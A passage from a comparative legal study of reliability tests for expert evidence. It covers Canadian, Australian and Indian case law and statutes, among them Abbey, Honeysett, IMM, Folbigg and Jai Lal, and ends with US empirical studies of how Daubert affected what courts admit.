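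Abbey appealed with new evidence about Totten's research. In 2017 the appeal court found that Totten had misrepresented his studies, including how many people he had interviewed and what kind of data he had reported (*Third trial ordered in Toronto murder case*, Red Deer Advocate). The court called his opinion on the tattoo "too unreliable" and ordered a third trial. Manishen's *R. v. Abbey* (2017) called this turn of events exceptional.

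The first trial judge's decision to exclude Totten's evidence looks better in hindsight, although he didn't know about the misrepresentations. Doherty also asked the right questions, since Totten lacked accurate data. The questions failed because the courts relied on Totten's own description of his research. A judge can test a method only if someone has checked the studies behind it, and in this case that didn't happen until after the conviction.

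### Why judges could do this alone

Canadian statutes left judges to decide the general test for admitting expert evidence. The Canada Evidence Act, which covers criminal trials, limits how many experts each side may call without permission but sets no such test. Reformers had tried to replace the case law with a code. The Law Reform Commission of Canada drafted one in 1975, and a uniform evidence bill reached the Senate in 1982, but neither became law. Many judges and lawyers preferred the flexible rules they already knew, and expert reliability played little part in the argument. The 1975 draft treated expert opinion much as the American rule of that year did, asking mainly whether it would help. Had the draft passed, Canada's Supreme Court would have had to find a reliability test in the wording of a statute, as the American majority did in *Daubert*.

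The Supreme Court of Canada's power to hear appeals from every province also helped. *J.-L.J.* came from Quebec, *Trochym* from Ontario and *White Burgess* from Nova Scotia. Provinces may write their own admissibility rules for civil cases, but the Court held that the judge-made rules apply unless a province clearly says otherwise. Several provinces required experts to certify that they understood their duty to the court, but Nova Scotia's rules expressly did not change the law on admissibility.

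Cost did not prevent the reform either. Reliability hearings cost money in Canada too, but nobody had to estimate how much before the test took effect. In *White Burgess* the judges simply said that the independence requirement should not make trials longer or more complex.

These conditions explain how Canadian judges could act, but not why they chose to. English judges also made their own law on experts, but in *Reed* they declined to create an enhanced test. Wrongful convictions are only part of the answer, because *Mohan* came in 1994, four years before the Morin report, and England had its own wrongful convictions in *Clark* and *Cannings*. In *Mohan*, the Supreme Court of Canada said it was worried that jurors would treat scientific opinion as nearly infallible. It made judges responsible for preventing that, and later cases and inquiries gave it reasons to go further.

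### The limits of scrutiny

The main criticism of the Canadian test is that a method courts have long accepted can pass the first step without anyone proving that it works. Judges allow this because they do not want to re-examine well-established techniques such as DNA matching in every trial. *Trochym* also lets a defendant challenge an old method, but, like the reasoned challenge in the English bill, this depends on whether the defence can afford it. Goudge's version would have made reliability a condition for all scientific evidence.

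Even the rule on new uses of existing knowledge depends on how a judge describes the use. In *R. v. Aitken*, discussed in *Expert evidence in the context of novel science* (2012), British Columbia's Court of Appeal considered whether a podiatrist could give evidence about a person's gait, and upheld the decision to admit it. Podiatrists know a great deal about how people walk. Whether they can recognise a particular person by gait, and how often they are wrong, is a separate question, much like the one about the arousal test in *J.-L.J.*

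Evidence of how often Canadian trial judges apply the test comes mostly from reported judgments, which are as poor a sample there as in the United States. Edmond, Cole and colleagues compare courts in four countries, including Canada, and begin with the observation that most American judges admit most forensic science. This is only indirect evidence about Canadian courts, and Edmond has long campaigned for stricter exclusion. But the *Abbey* appeals show how a court trying to apply the test could still admit an unreliable expert's evidence.

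The independence requirement has had some clear effect. In *R. v. McManus, 2017 ONCA 188*, Ontario's Court of Appeal found that a police officer who testified as an expert for the prosecution was not independent enough to do so. Judges are well placed to enforce this requirement because an expert's ties to a party often appear in the case file, while a method's error rate may be unknown.

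## Why did Australian courts decline to read a reliability test into their evidence statutes?

Canadian judges could develop their own test because no statute governed when to admit an expert's opinion. Most Australian courts apply a statute that allows opinions based on "specialised knowledge", almost the same phrase from which the *Daubert* majority derived a reliability test. Australian judges have quoted the *Daubert* passage on what counts as knowledge, but they have declined to make reliability a condition of admissibility.

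### Section 79 and its drafters

Under the uniform Evidence Acts, a party may not use an opinion to prove the fact it is about. Section 79 makes an exception for a witness who has "specialised knowledge based on the person's training, study or experience", if the opinion is "wholly or substantially based on that knowledge".

An opinion that passes section 79 can still be excluded under section 135 or section 137. Both depend on its probative value, meaning how far it could affect the likelihood of a disputed fact. Section 135 lets a judge refuse evidence if dangers such as confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its probative value. Section 137 requires a judge to refuse prosecution evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice to the defendant outweighs its probative value.

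The federal parliament and New South Wales passed the first of these Acts in 1995, and Tasmania, Victoria, the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory later followed. Queensland and South Australia still apply the common law to expert evidence. Western Australia kept it too, but in 2025 its government introduced a bill based on the uniform model. The newer section doesn't mention reliability, but under the older common law South Australian judges ask whether a subject can be "accepted as a reliable body of knowledge or experience".

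The Australian Law Reform Commission designed the uniform Acts after the federal government asked it in 1979 to review evidence law. The Commission thought this law was so complicated that it worked only because lawyers ignored much of it. According to its *Evidence Law Reform Stage 2* (1985), the draft bill was meant to let parties produce all their probative evidence and to give judges predictable rules, with as little discretion as possible. The Commission was more cautious about evidence against an accused person, to reduce the risk of wrongful convictions.

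The Commission considered requiring general acceptance, or support from a reputable body of opinion, and rejected both as too strict because they would exclude useful evidence and leave courts behind advances in science. Both tests depend on what other experts think, and the Commission was writing eight years before *Daubert*, so its objection does not necessarily apply to a test based on how often a method errs.

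In its final report, *Evidence* (1987), the Australian Law Reform Commission blamed most of the publicised problems with experts on poor disclosure before trial and defendants' lack of resources, both of which were outside its terms of reference.

### Makita and the 2005 review

In the first leading case on section 79, a worker named Sprowles slipped on concrete stairs, sued her employer, Makita, and won more than A$1 million. Almost ten years after the accident, her expert, a physicist named Morton, had measured how slippery the stairs and her shoes were. Most of his results met the Australian standard, but he thought the standard was too low. In 2001 the New South Wales Court of Appeal preferred the evidence of her co-workers, who had used the stairs for years without trouble.

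According to Justice Heydon, section 79 requires experts to identify their field and show expertise in it, identify and prove the facts behind their opinion, and explain how their expert knowledge, applied to those facts, leads to the conclusion. Federal Court judges later called part of this standard a "counsel of perfection" and tended to treat gaps in the factual basis as a question of weight.

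*Makita* requires experts to show their reasoning, but an expert can clearly explain an unsound method. Dennis Carlson's two-sign rule in *Kumho Tire*, for example, was easy to follow but untested.

In 2005 the Australian Law Reform Commission and its counterparts in New South Wales and Victoria reviewed the Acts. *Daubert* was well known by then, and the commissions asked whether the Acts needed a similar test. Most people they consulted were reasonably satisfied with section 79, and nobody who responded to their draft proposals commented on *Frye* or *Daubert*.

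The commissions recommended no change. They thought new criteria would not make new fields easier to assess and might create uncertainty. If evidence admitted under section 79 was weak or misleading, a judge could exclude it under section 135 or limit its use under section 136. Many people also asked for stricter enforcement of the existing rules. In one native title case, a government had made at least 1,100 objections to two expert reports. The commissions accepted there were "serious concerns" about lenient admission but preferred to address them through court rules and training.

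The lack of complaints about section 79 is weak evidence that it kept out unreliable methods. Lawyers see whether a court admits an expert and whether the jury convicts, but they seldom learn whether the expert was right.

### Tang: knowledge without reliability

A year later a robbery case raised the question directly. Dr Sutisno, an anatomist, compared poor security images of a robber with good police photographs of Hien Puoc Tang and told the jury that they showed the same man. She used facial mapping and body mapping, which involve comparing features of the face, body and posture.

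In *R v Tang* (2006), the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that the trial judge should not have admitted an expert's opinion on identity. Chief Justice Spigelman said that judges should focus on the words "specialised knowledge" and not on "an extraneous idea such as 'reliability'". He then adopted the definition from *Daubert*, under which knowledge means more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation". The prosecution had not shown that facial or body mapping was knowledge that could support an opinion about identity.

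The court nevertheless allowed Sutisno to testify at a retrial about similarities between the images as an "ad hoc expert", though the prosecution chose not to use the evidence. Ad hoc experts are a common law category for people who gain expertise during a case, for example by listening to an unclear recording many times. The category may make sense for recordings, since repeated listening can help someone make out the words. But studying photographs repeatedly does not teach anyone how many other people would look equally similar.

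Edmond (2008), in *Specialised Knowledge, the Exclusionary Discretions and Reliability*, pointed to a tension in the judgment. Spigelman called reliability extraneous, but he defined knowledge as known facts or ideas inferred from them "on good grounds". It is hard to see how a judge could decide whether the grounds are good without asking whether the method is reliable.

### Dasreef and Honeysett

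The High Court, Australia's final court of appeal, has twice enforced the requirement that an expert's opinion be linked to the expert's knowledge. In *Dasreef Pty Limited v Hawchar* (2011), a stonemason with a lung disease sued his employer over silica dust. A retired academic had estimated how much dust a worker would breathe when cutting sandstone with an angle grinder. He was well qualified in the general field, but he had seen someone use the tool in this way only once and had not measured the dust. The majority held that the court could not use his opinion to calculate the stonemason's exposure. It treated the missing link between knowledge and opinion as a question of admissibility rather than weight. The employer still lost, because other evidence supported the award.

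The High Court of Australia's *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014) also concerned body mapping. Three disguised men had robbed a suburban hotel in Sydney in 2008. One wore gloves, dark clothes and a white cloth over his head with only a slit for the eyes. The main evidence against Anthony Honeysett was DNA on a hammer left at the scene and on a T-shirt from the getaway car. The prosecution also called Maciej Henneberg, a professor of anatomy, to describe this robber's physical characteristics.

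Henneberg took one sensible precaution by recording the robber's features before he looked at any images of Honeysett. He then found that both men were thin, dark-skinned and right-handed, with a similar posture and a long head, and he saw no differences between them. But he took no measurements and did no statistical analysis. The prosecutor told the jury that the method was "reliable science", although a forensic photographer called by the defence knew of no studies of it.

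All five judges held that the trial court should not have admitted the evidence, and ordered a new trial. Henneberg knew a great deal about anatomy, but his opinion came from his subjective impression of the images. The judges noted that technical terms like "ectomorphic", which means skinny, made the likeness sound stronger than it was.

Honeysett's lawyers argued that knowledge counts as specialised only if there is an independent way to check the reliability of opinions based on it. The High Court did not decide this. The prosecution had conceded that Henneberg's only specialised knowledge was anatomy, so the judges could decide the appeal by finding that he had not used it. The Court has therefore neither adopted nor ruled out a validation requirement under section 79.

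### Tuite and IMM

Judges in Victoria tried to assess reliability under section 137 instead. In 2012 the state's Court of Appeal held that judges may consider reliability when weighing the probative value of prosecution evidence. In *Tuite v The Queen* (2015), a case about a new statistical method for interpreting DNA samples, it applied that holding to forensic science. The court accepted that section 79 contains no reliability test, but held that a judge applying section 137 should examine whether scientists had validated the method. It found that they had. A paper published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2017) described the decision as an application of *Daubert*.

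The High Court undercut this approach within a year in *IMM v The Queen* (2016), a case without expert witnesses. A man convicted of sexually abusing his step-granddaughter argued that the trial judge should have considered the girl's credibility and the reliability of her evidence when assessing its probative value. The Court rejected this argument by four votes to three, though it overturned the convictions for another reason.

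The majority relied mainly on the wording of the Act. Evidence is relevant if it could rationally affect the likelihood of a disputed fact "if it were accepted". The definition of probative value uses nearly the same words but leaves out that condition. The majority read the condition in, reasoning that evidence can influence a jury only if the jury accepts it. It also noted that the legislature had expressly told judges to consider reliability in a few sections, on hearsay from absent witnesses and on admissions, but not in section 137. Another section has judges warn juries about unreliable evidence, which implies that juries will hear it. The majority also made the practical point that judges usually rule on admissibility before they have heard all the evidence.

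Three judges thought the missing words mattered. One of them, Justice Gageler, pointed out that the Commission's reports had deliberately made reliability part of probative value but not of relevance. The majority replied that the Commission's view could not prevail over the text. On this point the minority has the better argument, because a condition that appears in only one of two definitions is most naturally read as applying only to that one.

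Gageler also thought that the disagreement would seldom change the result. On his reading, a judge could treat evidence as worthless only if no jury could rationally find it reliable. The majority's reading still lets a judge recognise that evidence is weak. The majority gave the example of a witness who briefly sees a stranger in fog, whose identification is weak even if the judge assumes that the jury accepts it.

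That example works because anyone can see that fog makes identification difficult, but a forensic method with an unknown error rate has no such visible flaw. Even a 1% false-match rate can leave most matches wrong when many people could have left the trace. A judge who must assume that the jury accepts a match has no reason to ask about that rate, and may treat weak evidence as close to conclusive. Edmond's *Icarus and the Evidence Act* calls taking forensic evidence "at its highest" incompatible with a rational response to expert opinion.

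*IMM* also weakened the commissions' reason for leaving section 79 unchanged in 2005. They had relied on section 135 to deal with weak expert evidence, but that section uses the same definition of probative value. Judges could still consider reliability as part of the risk of unfair prejudice, which is weighed against probative value. A New South Wales appeal judge suggested this in 2013, and the *IMM* majority mentioned it without rejecting it. A judge could accept, for example, that a match appears to be strong evidence but conclude that jurors would be misled because nobody knows its error rate.

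### Does the text settle the question?

The case for the Australian reading of section 79 rests on the section's text and history. The drafters used the word "reliable" elsewhere in the Act but not in this section. The section also accepts knowledge gained from experience alone, which would be hard to reconcile with requiring a validation study for every opinion. The drafters had also rejected stricter tests. In 1999 Justice Gaudron of the High Court said there was no reason to think that section 79 was narrower than the common law.

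But the American rule did not contain the word "reliable" in 1993 either, and it also accepted experience as a source of expertise. The Australian section is, if anything, more demanding, because it also requires the opinion to be based on the expert's knowledge. So the wording cannot explain why the two countries reached opposite results.

Edmond argues that judges can require reliability under the existing statute. In a 2008 article he proposed that they read section 79 as requiring "demonstrable reliability" whenever the prosecution offers an expert. He blamed the current approach on judges who treat formal training as a substitute for knowledge and rely on cross-examination, defence experts and jury directions to expose mistakes. He pointed out that scientists can test most forensic techniques, so a prosecutor who cannot show that a technique works is usually relying on one that nobody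 has properly tested.

Tim Game, Honeysett's barrister, made a similar argument in a 2020 paper published by the Australian Academy of Law. He agreed that judges were failing as gatekeepers at trial but did not blame the statute. He argued that section 79 already contains a reliability requirement and that *IMM* does not prevent courts from applying it.

Game's argument about *IMM* is sound. That case concerned the value of evidence that had already passed the other rules. Under section 79, the judge must first decide whether the witness has knowledge. If the judge had to assume that the witness did, the condition would have no effect.

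However, Edmond's stricter standard for the prosecution alone is hard to read into section 79, which uses the same words for prosecutors, defendants and civil litigants. A legislature could easily write such a standard, and the Commission's greater caution about evidence against an accused person would support it. Judges could also reach a similar result through section 137, which already applies only to prosecution evidence, if the High Court reconsidered *IMM*.

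Australian judges could have read a reliability test into section 79, and still could. They have had less reason to do so than American judges, because the section's history weighs against such a test and *IMM* leaves reliability to the jury. Lower courts have followed this approach. According to LEAP Legal Software's *Xie v R*, a computer-generated case summary, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held in 2021 that a lack of validation raised no issue under section 79.

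### Kathleen Folbigg

The strongest pressure for change has come from scientists, after the Kathleen Folbigg case. In 2003 a New South Wales jury convicted her of murdering three of her four young children and of the manslaughter of the fourth. According to Times Higher Education, there was little pathological evidence that anyone had smothered them. The case against her relied heavily on circumstantial evidence, including diary passages that people without relevant expertise had read as confessions.

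Scientists later found a genetic variant in Folbigg's two daughters that can cause fatal heart rhythms. A first inquiry accepted a mistaken interpretation of the genetic data and left the convictions in place. A second inquiry, which appointed the Australian Academy of Science as an independent adviser, reheard the genetic evidence and also heard from experts on grief and trauma who could interpret her diaries. Folbigg was pardoned and released in June 2023 after 20 years in prison, and the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed her convictions that December.

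The Australian Academy of Science asked every Australian jurisdiction to adopt a reliability standard for admitting evidence and to have independent bodies help select experts (*Scientists call for law reform following release of final report*). It also wants a way to correct mistakes after ordinary appeals have run out, a job the Criminal Cases Review Commission does in England.

The Australian Academy of Science described its reliability standard poorly in *Academy’s work to create a more science-aware justice system continues*, which said that courts should consider expert evidence only if it is "factual, not opinion or suspicion". Expert evidence is opinion by definition, so a court that took this literally would have to exclude all of it. The English draft bill's requirement that an opinion be soundly based would express the idea better.

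A reliability test would have addressed only part of what went wrong in Folbigg's case. It could have led a judge to question any expert who inferred murder from the rarity of four natural deaths in one family, as English courts had to do after the *Clark* and *Cannings* cases. It would not have excluded her diaries, which were not expert evidence, or led anyone to call experts on grief, which nobody did. The misread genetic data came up at an inquiry, where the rules of admissibility do not bind as they do at a trial. The Academy's other two proposals fit those failures better. The reliability test is more useful for evidence like that in *Tang* and *Honeysett*, where the prosecution offers a method that nobody has tested.

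Governments have done little about the proposal. New South Wales offered Folbigg A$2 million in 2025 but has not rewritten section 79. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Expert evidence*, a guide for trial judges last reviewed in April 2026, still sets out the original test and the definition of specialised knowledge from *Honeysett*. A national change would be slower because each parliament would have to amend its own Act, and any parliament that acted alone would make the law less uniform.

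## Why does India still have no reliability test for admitting expert evidence?

India's Parliament could have made reliability an explicit requirement when it replaced the national evidence statute in 2023, whereas Australia's judges had to work with an existing statute. Parliament widened the range of experts whom courts may hear but did not include a reliability test. Indian judges do consider whether an expert's method is sound, and several have cited *Daubert*, but they mostly consider it when deciding how much weight to give the opinion.

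### From section 45 to section 39

Section 45 of the Indian Evidence Act 1872 made the opinions of people "specially skilled" in foreign law, science, art, handwriting or finger impressions "relevant facts". *Judicial Gatekeeping of Scientific Evidence and Experts in Criminal Adjudications* (Bhadra and Aggarwal, 2021) explains that section 136 required the judge to admit evidence of a fact that would be relevant if proved, "and not otherwise". So once a witness counted as skilled, judges normally admitted the opinion. Another section made the grounds of an opinion relevant too, so a party could explore them, but the opinion did not need sound grounds to be admitted.

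An Indian court could still have derived a reliability test from the phrase "specially skilled", much as the *Daubert* majority derived one from the word "knowledge", but this would have been harder because the Indian phrase describes the witness, not the method.

The new statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam (Hindi for "Indian Evidence Act"), took effect on 1 July 2024, according to India Code's *The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023* (2023). Saraf, a law student, explains in the essay *The Politics of Proof* that section 39 repeats the old section 45 and adds the words "or any other field". He treats this as a move from a closed list to an open one. The change may be smaller, since Bhadra and Aggarwal regarded the old list as illustrative, and courts had already heard opinions on footprints and apple harvests. But a lawyer can no longer object that a doubtful field is neither a science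 nor an art, which was one of the few objections the old wording allowed.

Section 169 also weakens judges' incentive to screen experts. It carries over an older rule that wrongly admitting evidence is not by itself a reason for a new trial if the remaining evidence justifies the decision. A trial judge who admits a dubious expert's evidence therefore runs little risk of reversal when the other evidence is sufficient.

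### What the parliamentary committee considered

The government had plenty of advice. The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Home Affairs, in its *Two Hundred Forty Eighth Report* (2023) on the bill, says that a committee led by the vice chancellor of National Law University, Delhi, had gathered more than 3,200 suggestions on criminal law reform by 2022. The Home Ministry also consulted judges, state governments, law schools and more than 1,000 police officers.

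The parliamentary committee held twelve meetings on the bill but made no recommendation on clause 39, which covers experts, and approved it with the other clauses. Its recommendations mainly concerned electronic records, though they also covered matters such as the testimony of accomplices and wrong cross-references. Members accepted that digital files are easy to tamper with and asked for a rule requiring a proper chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled an item.

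The ministry had told the committee that it wanted to solve problems including a low conviction rate and "inadequate use of forensic evidence". Ministers wanted courts to see more forensic evidence, whereas the English Law Commission had set out to keep unreliable evidence away from juries. A reliability test would have worked against the Indian aim, at least at first, because judges would have used it to exclude some of the evidence the government wanted courts to see.

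### Reliability as a matter of weight

The leading case on how Indian judges assess experts is the Supreme Court's *State of Himachal Pradesh v. Jai Lal and Ors* (1999). In 1983, scab disease spoiled apples across the state. The government bought and destroyed about 30,000 tonnes of diseased fruit, and prosecutors later accused growers and officials of recording more apples than the growers had delivered.

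The case depended on P. C. Panwar, a district horticulture officer who had estimated how much each orchard could produce. He visited the orchards in November 1984, after the following year's harvest. He based his estimates on the number of spurs, the short shoots that bear fruit, but did not give the number in his report. He had no training in assessing crops, and he admitted that a bumper crop can be twice the average. For some orchards, his maximum estimate was well above the quantity the state had bought, which suggested that the growers were telling the truth.

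The trial judge believed him and convicted. The High Court acquitted everyone in 1996, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1999. The Supreme Court described an expert's role as advisory and held that an expert's credibility depends on the reasons, data and materials behind the conclusions. It said scientific opinion becomes a factor in the case if it is "intelligible, convincing and tested".

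A gatekeeping judge would ask much the same questions. The appeal judges even doubted whether Panwar counted as an expert, which is a question about admissibility. But they asked these questions years after the convictions, mainly to explain why his opinion proved so little. A rule of admissibility would have required the trial judge to answer them before hearing him, although a judge who found Panwar convincing might have admitted his opinion anyway.

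India's Supreme Court came closest to stating a reliability test in *Ramesh Chandra Agrawal v. Regency Hospital*, a 2009 medical negligence case. It required that expert evidence come from a recognised field, rest on "reliable principles" and be given by a qualified witness. Canada's test began with a similarly brief statement in *Mohan*, and its Supreme Court later supplied criteria that trial judges had to apply. India's Court supplied criteria in *Dharam Deo Yadav v. State of U.P.* (2014), a murder case in which DNA had identified the victim's remains. Bhadra and Aggarwal report that these were the *Daubert* factors and some additions, such as whether people use the method outside court. But the same judgment described forensic evidence as free from the weaknesses of human witnesses, such as forgetfulness, and a judge who believes this has little reason to apply the factors strictly.

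Lower courts have not required every expert to satisfy either judgment. Some have been demanding. In 2018 the Sikkim High Court gave no weight to an age estimate from X-rays because the expert had not explained how she got it from the fusion of the bones. Others have relied on precedent instead of evidence about the method. In 2010 the Delhi High Court repeated an old Supreme Court statement that fingerprint identification "does not admit of any mistake or doubt". In 2002 the Punjab and Haryana High Court had called fingerprint identification "absolutely reliable" and accepted that an experienced examiner's opinion could support a conviction without other evidence. Bhadra and Aggarwal contrast these claims with research in which examiners changed about 10% of their conclusions when they saw the same prints again.

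### Narcoanalysis and the Constitution

The Supreme Court's most detailed discussion of reliability came in a case it decided on other grounds. Indian police had been using three techniques on suspects, sometimes without their consent: narcoanalysis, in which an anaesthetist injects a drug that makes people talk more freely; the polygraph; and a brain-wave test meant to show whether someone recognises details of a crime. In 2008 a court in Pune had convicted a woman of murder partly because the brain-wave test supposedly showed that she remembered the poisoning.

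In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India reviewed the evidence on each technique. The judges quoted American and British scientific reviews that doubted the polygraph. They also warned that some people under the drug can still lie, while others become highly suggestible. They summarised *Frye* and *Daubert* and linked the reliability of scientific evidence to the right to a fair trial, so Bhadra and Aggarwal are wrong to write that the Court did not comment on the reliability of the science.

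They are right, however, about the basis of the ruling. The Supreme Court of India held that forcing anyone to take the tests violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Even results obtained with consent are inadmissible on their own, because the person does not consciously control the responses. Police may still use other evidence that a voluntary test helps them find. The ruling strongly protected suspects and kept three doubtful techniques out of most trials. But it gave judges no help with bite marks, handwriting or fingerprints, because comparing them does not require the suspect to reveal anything from memory, even though the method may be unsound.

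### DNA evidence up to 2026

DNA profiling has a much better scientific basis than any of these methods, yet Indian judges often treat it with more suspicion than fingerprints. Talukdar (2026), in *Conclusiveness of DNA Reports in Indian rape cases*, explains that the Supreme Court classes a DNA report as opinion evidence under the expert section, so its value varies from case to case. High Courts have convicted on consistent testimony even when a DNA report pointed the other way. Talukdar attributes this caution mainly to how police and laboratories handle samples and to judges' preference for traditional evidence.

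The worry about sample handling is sound. Suppose only one person in a billion shares a DNA profile, but in 1 case in 500 the sample is accidentally contaminated with the suspect's DNA. An innocent suspect then has about a 1 in 500 chance of matching, and the one-in-a-billion figure has almost no effect on that risk.

In *Rahul v. State of Delhi* (2022), the Supreme Court acquitted three men whom lower courts had sentenced to death for a rape and murder. It faulted those courts partly for not examining the basis of the DNA findings or whether the expert had applied the techniques reliably. The second question is close to the last requirement of the American Rule 702, but the Court used it to discount reports already admitted. In *Kattavellai v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2025), another acquittal in a capital case, the Court ordered police throughout the country to keep a chain-of-custody register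 and to get DNA samples to a laboratory within 48 hours.

Courts continued to focus on procedure in 2026. In September the Gujarat High Court upheld a man's acquittal of rape and held a DNA report inadmissible because the prosecution had not called the expert who did the test (LiveLaw (2026), *Rape*). The ruling concerned who must testify, not whether the method works. In December the Supreme Court reduced a rape conviction to attempted rape and stressed the importance of DNA profiling in sexual assault cases (Mittal (2026), *Medical Examination & DNA Profiling Of Accused Significant In Sexual Assault Cases*). In June it had allowed a DNA test in a paternity dispute although a criminal court had acquitted the alleged father of rape (Mittal (2026), *Acquittal In Rape Case Doesn't Bar Scientific Determination Of Paternity*). The judges wanted more DNA testing and better handling of samples,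 which makes sense for a method that scientists have already validated but is much less useful for one that nobody has tested.

### One judge for both questions

India abolished juries in ordinary criminal trials in the decades after independence, and the 2023 Act dropped the last references to them. So the judge who rules on admissibility also decides the facts. If she finds a bite-mark expert's method unsound, the verdict should be the same whether she excludes the opinion or hears it and gives it no weight. Even if she excludes it, she will still remember it.

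Indian judges, unlike juries, must give written reasons, so an appeal court can see why a judge believed an expert and correct a mistake, as happened in *Jai Lal*. But the growers and officials in that case waited about six years for the High Court to acquit them, and a defendant in prison would have spent those years there.

A test would still help, because it would require a judge to ask about the method even when the defence has not raised it and the conclusion fits the rest of the evidence. A judge who weighs an expert's opinion alongside a confession and eyewitness testimony can easily accept a bad method because it points to the person who already seems guilty.

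### Proposals that never became law

The Law Commission of India, which advises the government on reform, reviewed the whole Evidence Act in its 69th report (1977) and again in its 185th (2003). It proposed adding subjects such as footprints, palm prints and typewriting to section 45, which lists the subjects on which experts may testify. It also proposed that experts give the other side a report before testifying and owe the court a duty that overrides any duty to the client. These rules would have made experts easier to challenge, but would not have required proof that their methods work. Parliament did not enact the proposals, and section 45 kept its old list until 2024.

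The Commission's 271st report, in July 2017, included a draft bill to regulate DNA profiling. The bill would have created a board to oversee the field and required laboratories to be accredited to test DNA for the courts. Like the English Forensic Science Regulator's code, it would have checked quality before a case reached trial. The government introduced a version in 2018, and the lower house passed it in January 2019, but it lapsed when that house was dissolved for the general election. The government reintroduced it that July. In 2021, a parliamentary committee raised concerns about privacy and the proposed DNA databases. The government withdrew the bill in July 2023, saying that a 2022 law on identifying suspects already covered most of it.

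That law, the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, gives the police wide powers to collect and store biological samples but does not create the independent regulator or the accreditation scheme. Talukdar points out that nobody oversees the National Crime Records Bureau's handling of the database, and that the rules contain no penalty for ignoring its procedures. The government thus kept the part of the project that helps investigators but dropped the checks on laboratories. Privacy concerns do not fully explain that choice, since they applied more to the databases than to accreditation.

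### Too few scientists

India's new criminal procedure code, which took effect on the same day as the evidence statute, will add to the laboratories' work. It requires a forensic expert to visit the scene and collect evidence for any offence punishable by seven years or more in prison, and gives states up to five years to bring this requirement into force.

Many laboratories were already short of staff. Project 39A, a criminal justice programme at National Law University, Delhi, found about 40% of approved posts vacant in the government laboratories it studied. Talukdar notes that in November 2024 the Supreme Court blamed forensic delays on poor administration, inadequate facilities and a lack of trained people. By then the central government had approved two schemes, together worth about 43 billion rupees (roughly $500 million), for seven new central laboratories, nine university campuses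 and better state laboratories.

Money alone will not make forensic work consistent. Between 2014 and 2022 central bodies issued at least six sets of forensic guidelines or manuals, some states wrote their own, and many laboratories have separate procedures. Most are recommendations with no penalty for ignoring them. A judge checking whether an analyst followed the standard procedure would first have to decide which procedure counts as standard.

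### Which explanation fits?

Weak demand from litigants is the explanation with the most direct support. Bhadra and Aggarwal searched Indian case databases and found no judge or lawyer who had referred to the US National Academy of Sciences' 2009 report, which criticised many forensic methods for lack of validation. Their search was preliminary, but the result fits the pattern in Indian cases, where lawyers usually challenge the handling of a sample or the absence of a witness. Many defendants cannot pay for an expert who could challenge the method itself. India also has no equivalent of the American companies that lobbied for strict gatekeeping to defend themselves against mass injury suits.

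Overloaded courts are another plausible obstacle. About 90% of the 44,785 rape cases involving women before trial courts in 2022 were still pending, according to the crime statistics Talukdar cites. A separate hearing on reliability would lengthen some of these cases, and without a jury it would save little time later. But the backlog cannot explain why courts failed to apply a stricter standard in their final judgments, since that would have required no extra hearing.

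The shortage of good laboratories explains the government's reluctance to adopt a reliability test better than it explains the judges'. If judges demanded validated methods and accredited laboratories, prosecutors would lose evidence they cannot quickly replace. But the shortage is also a reason to have a test, because nobody else is checking the laboratories' work.

Indian procedure defers to state experts by letting courts use the reports of certain government scientists without calling them to testify, although courts can summon them. Saraf notes that many laboratories also remain administratively linked to the investigating agencies. Drawing on the historian Elizabeth Kolsky, he traces this deference to colonial officials who distrusted Indian witnesses and relied instead on doctors, photographs and fingerprints, before anyone had set standards for such evidence. This history helps explain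 judges' early faith in fingerprints but does not explain their caution about DNA evidence, which also comes from government laboratories.

These explanations could all hold even if Parliament never considered and rejected a reliability test. England's reform failed after ministers weighed its costs. The 2023 bill gave India a ready opportunity to add a test, but there is little sign that anyone with influence over the bill pressed for one.

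### Would a test help?

Saraf wants a law requiring experts' methods to be reliable, along with short pretrial hearings, court-appointed experts for poor defendants and independent laboratories. He would start with pilot schemes in a few districts. Bhadra and Aggarwal also want guidelines on admissibility, but they doubt that legislation alone would work, because judges have little scientific training, the studies needed to validate a method may not exist, and the system could not easily cope with reopening old convictions. They add that American judges also struggled to apply the *Daubert* factors.

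The best evidence for those who urge caution is *Jaga Arjan Dangar v. State of Gujarat* (2018), in which the Gujarat High Court considered a technique called brain fingerprinting. The court rightly asked about the error rate and recognised that no science is 100% accurate. But it accepted, without an independent source, the claim that fewer than 1% of results were wrong. Two of its three sources were by Lawrence Farwell, who invented and patented the technique. Other researchers had accused Farwell of leaving out unfavourable data and counting the same participants more than once.

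Talukdar expects binding forensic protocols and an independent regulator to help more than changing how judges rule on experts. For DNA this is probably the better priority, since the main danger is a spoiled sample, which a judge cannot repair. Protocols and a regulator would do less for methods such as bite-mark comparison, where examiners can follow the protocol perfectly without knowing how often the method is wrong.

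## Do reliability tests change what courts admit?

India's judges assess expert methods without a reliability test, which raises the question of how much difference a test makes. Most of the measurements come from the United States, where researchers can compare federal courts before and after *Daubert* changed their test in 1993, and compare states that then made different choices. These measurements show that federal judges became stricter in civil cases. There is much less evidence that a state's choice of test mattered, or that *Daubert* helped criminal defendants much.

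### Federal civil courts before and after 1993

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill (2001) read 399 federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. In these opinions, judges excluded about half of the challenged expert evidence before *Daubert* and as much as 70% in the years after it. Carol Krafka and colleagues (2002) surveyed federal judges, who reported excluding or limiting challenged expert evidence in 25% of cases before the decision and 41% about five years after it.

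But judges did not necessarily use the new factors. In the later survey, they most often gave traditional reasons for excluding evidence, such as irrelevance or poor qualifications, and only 18% of the reported exclusions were for unreliability.

Both studies left out cases that settled before anyone challenged an expert. South Carolina's federal court required parties to file details of their experts, so its records include such cases. A comparison of 91 civil case files from 1991–92 with 100 from 2005–06 found that the average number of plaintiffs' experts per case fell from 3.2 to 2.1, while the change for defendants was not statistically significant. Motions to exclude an expert rose from 10 to 32, and 28 of the later ones targeted plaintiffs' experts. The number of motions that attacked the substance of an expert's evidence rose from two to 25. Judges ruled on only six of the 42 motions,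 because the other cases settled first.

Other things also changed in the federal courts in those years, and local judges warned the researchers against attributing every change to *Daubert*. But lawyers cited *Daubert*'s factors in their motions, which is fairly direct evidence that they were using the new test.

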